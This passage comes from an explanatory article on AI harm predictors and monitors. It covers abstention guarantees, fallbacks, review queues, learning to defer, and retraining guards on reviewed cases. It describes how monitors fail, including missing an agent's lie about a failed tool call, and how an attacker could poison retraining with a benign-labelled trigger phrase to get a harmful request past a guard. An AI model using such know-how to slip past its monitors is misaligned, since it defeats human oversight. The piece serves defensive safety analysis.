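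The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task. Running Rejectron separately at each of $H$ steps would need about $H^2$ times as much data, or 10,000 times as much for a 100-step task. If the total cost of a task is bounded, SeqRejectron needs a number of records proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for a failure rate of $\epsilon$. When the expert's choices are partly random, the number of records must be at least proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$.

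Stopping halfway through a task can itself be dangerous, so the researchers also bound the total cost when the expert takes over after the stop. This total includes any damage that the agent's earlier actions make unavoidable. The bound assumes an expert is available to take over at that moment.

The guarantees weaken gradually if no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. But the relevant error is the probability of deviating at least once during the whole task. A policy with an independent 1% chance of deviating at each step will deviate at least once in about 63% of 100-step tasks.

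### What the guarantees mean for neural harm predictors

The PQ and online guarantees hold only if the true rule belongs to a class of limited VC dimension. Feng and colleagues used 85,164 labelled conversations. With that many, an equal number of unlabelled test conversations and a VC dimension of only 10, the PQ bound allows abstention on up to 11% of familiar inputs and errors on up to 21% of test inputs. Linear rules on 4,000 features have a VC dimension of about 4,000, which raises the bound above 100%. A real guard may do much better than these worst-case figures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

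Large networks cause a more basic problem for Rejectron. They are flexible enough to fit every training label and still give the opposite answer on almost any other input. A search for disagreement would find such networks and make the system abstain on nearly everything, including new inputs that resemble the training data. A developer can prevent this by restricting the class of candidate rules, but the restriction may exclude the true rule. If the class contains only rules about whether a tool was called, and none about whether the call succeeded, no candidate will disagree with the predictor on a lie about the call's success, so the system won't abstain.

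The labels must also follow the same rule in training and use. They don't if a developer changes the definition of harm, or if annotators mark a coded slur as safe, since every rule that fits their labels then repeats the error. Random outcomes are also a problem. Rejectron can be adapted to randomly wrong labels if, for every input, the probability of a wrong label stays below a known limit under one half. The server restart that does harm half the time doesn't meet this condition. More generally, when the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of both familiar and test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee to keep both abstentions and errors below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% when $\eta=1\%$.

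Even when a guarantee applies, finding the right rules may take too much computation. Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled data. Kalai and Kanade note that this is NP-hard for many simple classes. They add that developers can use neural networks for the search, but without theoretical guarantees.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives faster algorithms for a few classes, including decision trees and halfspaces. A halfspace flags an input when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The algorithms assume that the familiar inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. With $p$ features and noisy labels, the running time for halfspaces is about $p^{1/\epsilon^4}$, which is $p^{10{,}000}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$.

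*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the familiar distribution, an efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole batch of inputs yields an efficient method for judging each input, and vice versa. Both tasks are believed to be intractable even for halfspaces that leave a clear margin between the two labels.

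They also show that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test data. The developer of an action predictor could obtain some of these labels by running the actions in an isolated copy of the system. The proof still requires that harm depend on a weighted sum of known features, which is probably not true of the lie about the failed tool call.

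## What happens after the predictor abstains

When a predictor abstains, a fallback must decide how to handle an input that may or may not be harmful, and it may have no more information than the predictor had. For example, after a guard abstains on a coded message, the software still has to deliver the message, withhold it or refer it to someone else.

### Choosing a fallback

A fallback makes the system safer only if it does less damage than the predictor would have done on the same abstained inputs, with delays included. Each kind of fallback meets that condition in different circumstances:

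| Fallback | When it is safer than the prediction |
|---|---|
| Block | Refusing a harmless input does little damage |
| Human review | Reviewers judge these particular inputs better, and do so before the harm occurs |
| Slower or independent predictor | It has better information, or its errors differ from the first predictor's |
| Less capable model | It lacks the ability to do the harm in question |
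| Safe default action | The action is harmless in every state where the system might abstain |

Human review can be worse than blocking every action. If a miss again adds 4 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1, blocking all five cloud-tool actions, three of which do harm, gives a loss of 2. A reviewer who misjudges each action with probability 0.3 gives an expected loss of 4.2, or 6.7 if each review adds 0.5. Even if reviewing adds no loss, the reviewer would need an error rate below one in seven to beat blocking.

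### The review queue

Suppose a guard reads ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 1% of the harmless ones for human review. At five minutes each, those roughly 100,000 reviews take about 8,300 hours, a day's work for more than 1,000 people. Feng and colleagues' best combination of signals had an average recall of roughly 46%. At that rate, the guard would catch 46 of the harmful conversations, and about one flagged conversation in 2,200 would be harmful. A reviewer who handles 96 conversations a day would see a harmful one about once every 23 working days.

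The queue can also grow suddenly. It would nearly double if 1% of traffic switched to a new language and the detector were as sensitive to that language as theirs was to Swahili.

People get worse at reviewing commands as a session goes on. Paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

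A second-stage filter like the one in Claude Code can shorten the queue. The rates for that classifier imply that its second stage kept about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct detections. If a filter for conversations did equally well, the numbers would be:

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 100,000 | 4,700 |
| Hours of work | 8,300 | 400 |
| Harmful conversations that reach a reviewer | 46 | 41 |
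| Flags per real case | 2,200 | 116 |

The filter releases five harmful conversations that a person would otherwise have seen, and it could do much worse on novel inputs. If a novelty detector flags the lie about a failed tool call, a filter that has also learned "tool calls are safe" will release it. According to Anthropic, the second stage in Claude Code gets the same input as the first except for a final instruction to reason carefully. It therefore adds computation but no information. The agent's arguments don't influence either stage, though, because the software removes the agent's messages before the classifier reads the record.

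### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It has redirected new orders there and copied 60% of the old records when the next step requires an unfamiliar tool, and the predictor abstains. If the agent stops, staff can't find 40% of the existing orders in the new database. If it switches back, the orders placed since the redirect are missing from the old one. If it continues, it runs a command that neither the predictor nor a person has assessed.

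A guarantee can leave out what happens after the predictor abstains. In the basic version of their framework, Goel and colleagues count losses only up to the moment the agent stops. That is reasonable for their example of a self-driving car, trained on dry roads, that pulls over in a blizzard, but it would not be for a car in a tunnel with nowhere to pull over.

Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent runs without a user interface, the software terminates it, which would leave the database half moved. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents take sensitive security actions to pause ambiguous ones for human approval and to "fail closed", meaning refuse, when no review is available. Refusing is a good default only until the redirect happens.

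An agent has to plan its task around a conservative default policy from the start. One such policy permits a step only if there is a tested way back from the state it leads to. For example, an agent moving orders to a new database would first copy all the records, then redirect the orders, and keep both databases up to date until someone had checked the result. An abstention during the copying would then only delay the work. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so the system has to resolve any uncertainty before taking them.

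In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose an idealised agent that rates each plan by its worst expected result under a set of plausible world models and can defer to a mentor. Suppose a successful move is worth 1 and a failure halfway loses 10. If three plausible models put the probability of failure at 0, 2% and 40%, the expected values are 1, 0.78 and −3.4. The agent uses the worst value, −3.4, and so has reason to leave the job to the mentor before starting the move.

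Cohen and Hutter prove that, under assumptions about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an unprecedented event, and that it defers to its mentor less and less often. Like similar Bayesian guarantees, this one depends on a prior that includes the true world model or something close to it, as Plaut and colleagues point out. The mentor must also know what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

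### Do people judge novel inputs better?

Developers often assume that a reviewer who receives a deferred case works as well as one who never had an AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, who could have any combination of three conditions. A model rated the likelihood of each condition. For one group of clinicians, the software replaced all of the model's wrong ratings, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the affected ratings:

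| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Some clinicians may have read a deferral as "no", even though they had confirmed beforehand that it meant neither yes nor no. A reviewer of conversations could make the same mistake if the screen shows scores for fraud and violence but leaves a third category blank. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

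Other work also finds that how a deferral is presented affects people's performance. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people judging wildlife conservation data did significantly better when they were told that the system was deferring but were not shown its prediction.

Neither experiment selected cases for being novel to the model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, did. They trained simple linear models on defendants aged about 25 and over, or on longer biographies, and treated younger defendants and shorter biographies as novel. Crowdworkers judged the same cases without help:

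| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, novel | Model, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant violate the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will the defendant reoffend? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead shrank on novel cases in all three tasks, but people were more accurate than the model in only one, by less than a percentage point. In the two tasks about defendants, people also lost accuracy, though less than the model did. The crowdworkers were not judges, and current models are far stronger, so the figures don't apply to guards. But they do show that an input can be both novel to a model and hard for people.

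With AI help, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on novel defendants than on familiar ones, but this was not true for biographies. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found similar variation when it fitted a weighted combination of human and AI forecasts on some topics and tested it on another. Accuracy fell little or not at all on some topics, but the relationship between human and AI forecasts shifted in ways that were hard to anticipate.

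### Learning to defer

Learning-to-defer methods train the predictor and the rule for handing cases over together, using records of what the reviewer decided. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version. The network gets one extra output, "defer" ($\perp$), and its loss for an input with correct label $y$ and reviewer's answer $m$ is

$$-\ln p_y-\mathbb 1[m=y]\,\ln p_\perp$$

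The second term rewards deferral only where the reviewer was right. If the reviewer is right with probability $r$ on an input $x$, the outputs that minimise the expected loss are

$$p_y=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1+r}\qquad p_\perp=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The system therefore defers when $r$ is at least the probability of the most likely label. If the probability of "safe" is 0.7 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time ($r = 0.9$), the outputs are 0.37 for "safe", 0.16 for "harmful" and 0.47 for "defer".

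This rule improves on a fixed confidence threshold because it avoids sending hard cases to a reviewer who would do even worse than the predictor. However, it doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. If a guard assigns a 98% probability to the lie about a failed tool call being safe, it won't pass the case to the reviewer, even if the reviewer would be right 95% of the time. On a novel input, the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is also an extrapolation.

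The reviewer's accuracy changes too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method gives the deferral rule a running record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were correct. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed standard learning to defer, although the reviewers whose accuracy changed were all simulated. A deployed system gets the reviewer's answers only on cases it defers, and someone has to verify those answers, which for a harm predictor may happen late or never.

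### Fallbacks in use

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and users were notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Fable 5's system card, the fallback left the model performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

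After a false alarm, a weaker answer does less damage than a refusal, so the developer can set a more cautious threshold. If a false alarm loses only 0.1 instead of 1, and the weaker answer still prevents the harm, the earlier loss-based threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. But a request the classifiers miss still goes to the strongest model. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

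Anthropic deliberately started by blocking almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The new classifier still flags professional research on subjects such as virology and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely harmless.

Users tolerate a visible fallback better than a hidden one. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed a policy of secretly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research after researchers accused the company of sabotage. However, an attacker can learn from a visible block what to change, then edit the message and retry. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks.

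OpenAI has used several kinds of fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company's monitors sent high-risk security requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users could regain access by verifying their identity. For its later cybersecurity models, the company may suspend access while it reviews suspicious activity. If a customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that sends individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to a slower reasoning model, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT quoted in Willison (2025).

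Human reviewers can also make a decision that later looks wrong. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account, and reviewers banned it. They did not refer it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan of violence, which was their threshold for a referral. Police allege that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports.

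### Reviewed cases as training data

The predictor can learn from reviewed cases how to judge inputs that were once novel. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had got past Claude Code's classifier, and Anthropic used them to strengthen it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

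This feedback can also make the predictor worse, because harmful cases are so rare. Suppose the reviewers of the 100,000 false alarms wrongly label 1% of them harmful and correctly label 90% of the 46 real cases. The new training data would contain about 1,000 false "harmful" labels and 41 true ones. With the second-stage filter, there would be 47 false labels and 37 true ones, so more than half of the "harmful" labels would still be wrong. A second reviewer could check every "harmful" label with little extra work, since there are so few.

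The 54 harmful conversations that the guard missed never reach a reviewer. If the developer labels every unflagged conversation as safe, these 54 enter the training data mislabeled and reinforce the error that let them through. Random checks would rarely find them, because only about one in 183,000 unflagged conversations is harmful. Finding one would take about 15,000 hours of review on average.

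An attacker can corrupt the retraining data even if every label is correct. Suppose the attacker sends hundreds of harmless questions that all contain an odd phrase. The detector flags them as novel, reviewers correctly mark them safe, and the retrained guard learns to associate the phrase with safety. The attacker then adds the phrase to a request for stolen card numbers. The novelty detector may be even easier to influence, since 20 reviewed conversations were enough to make Feng and colleagues' detector classify Swahili as familiar.

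A developer can limit this by capping how many training cases come from one account, and by adding recently common phrases to known attacks and testing each new version on them. Anthropic's biology update added a step between user traffic and the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for what to flag, consulted experts, generated new training data from those rules, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests.
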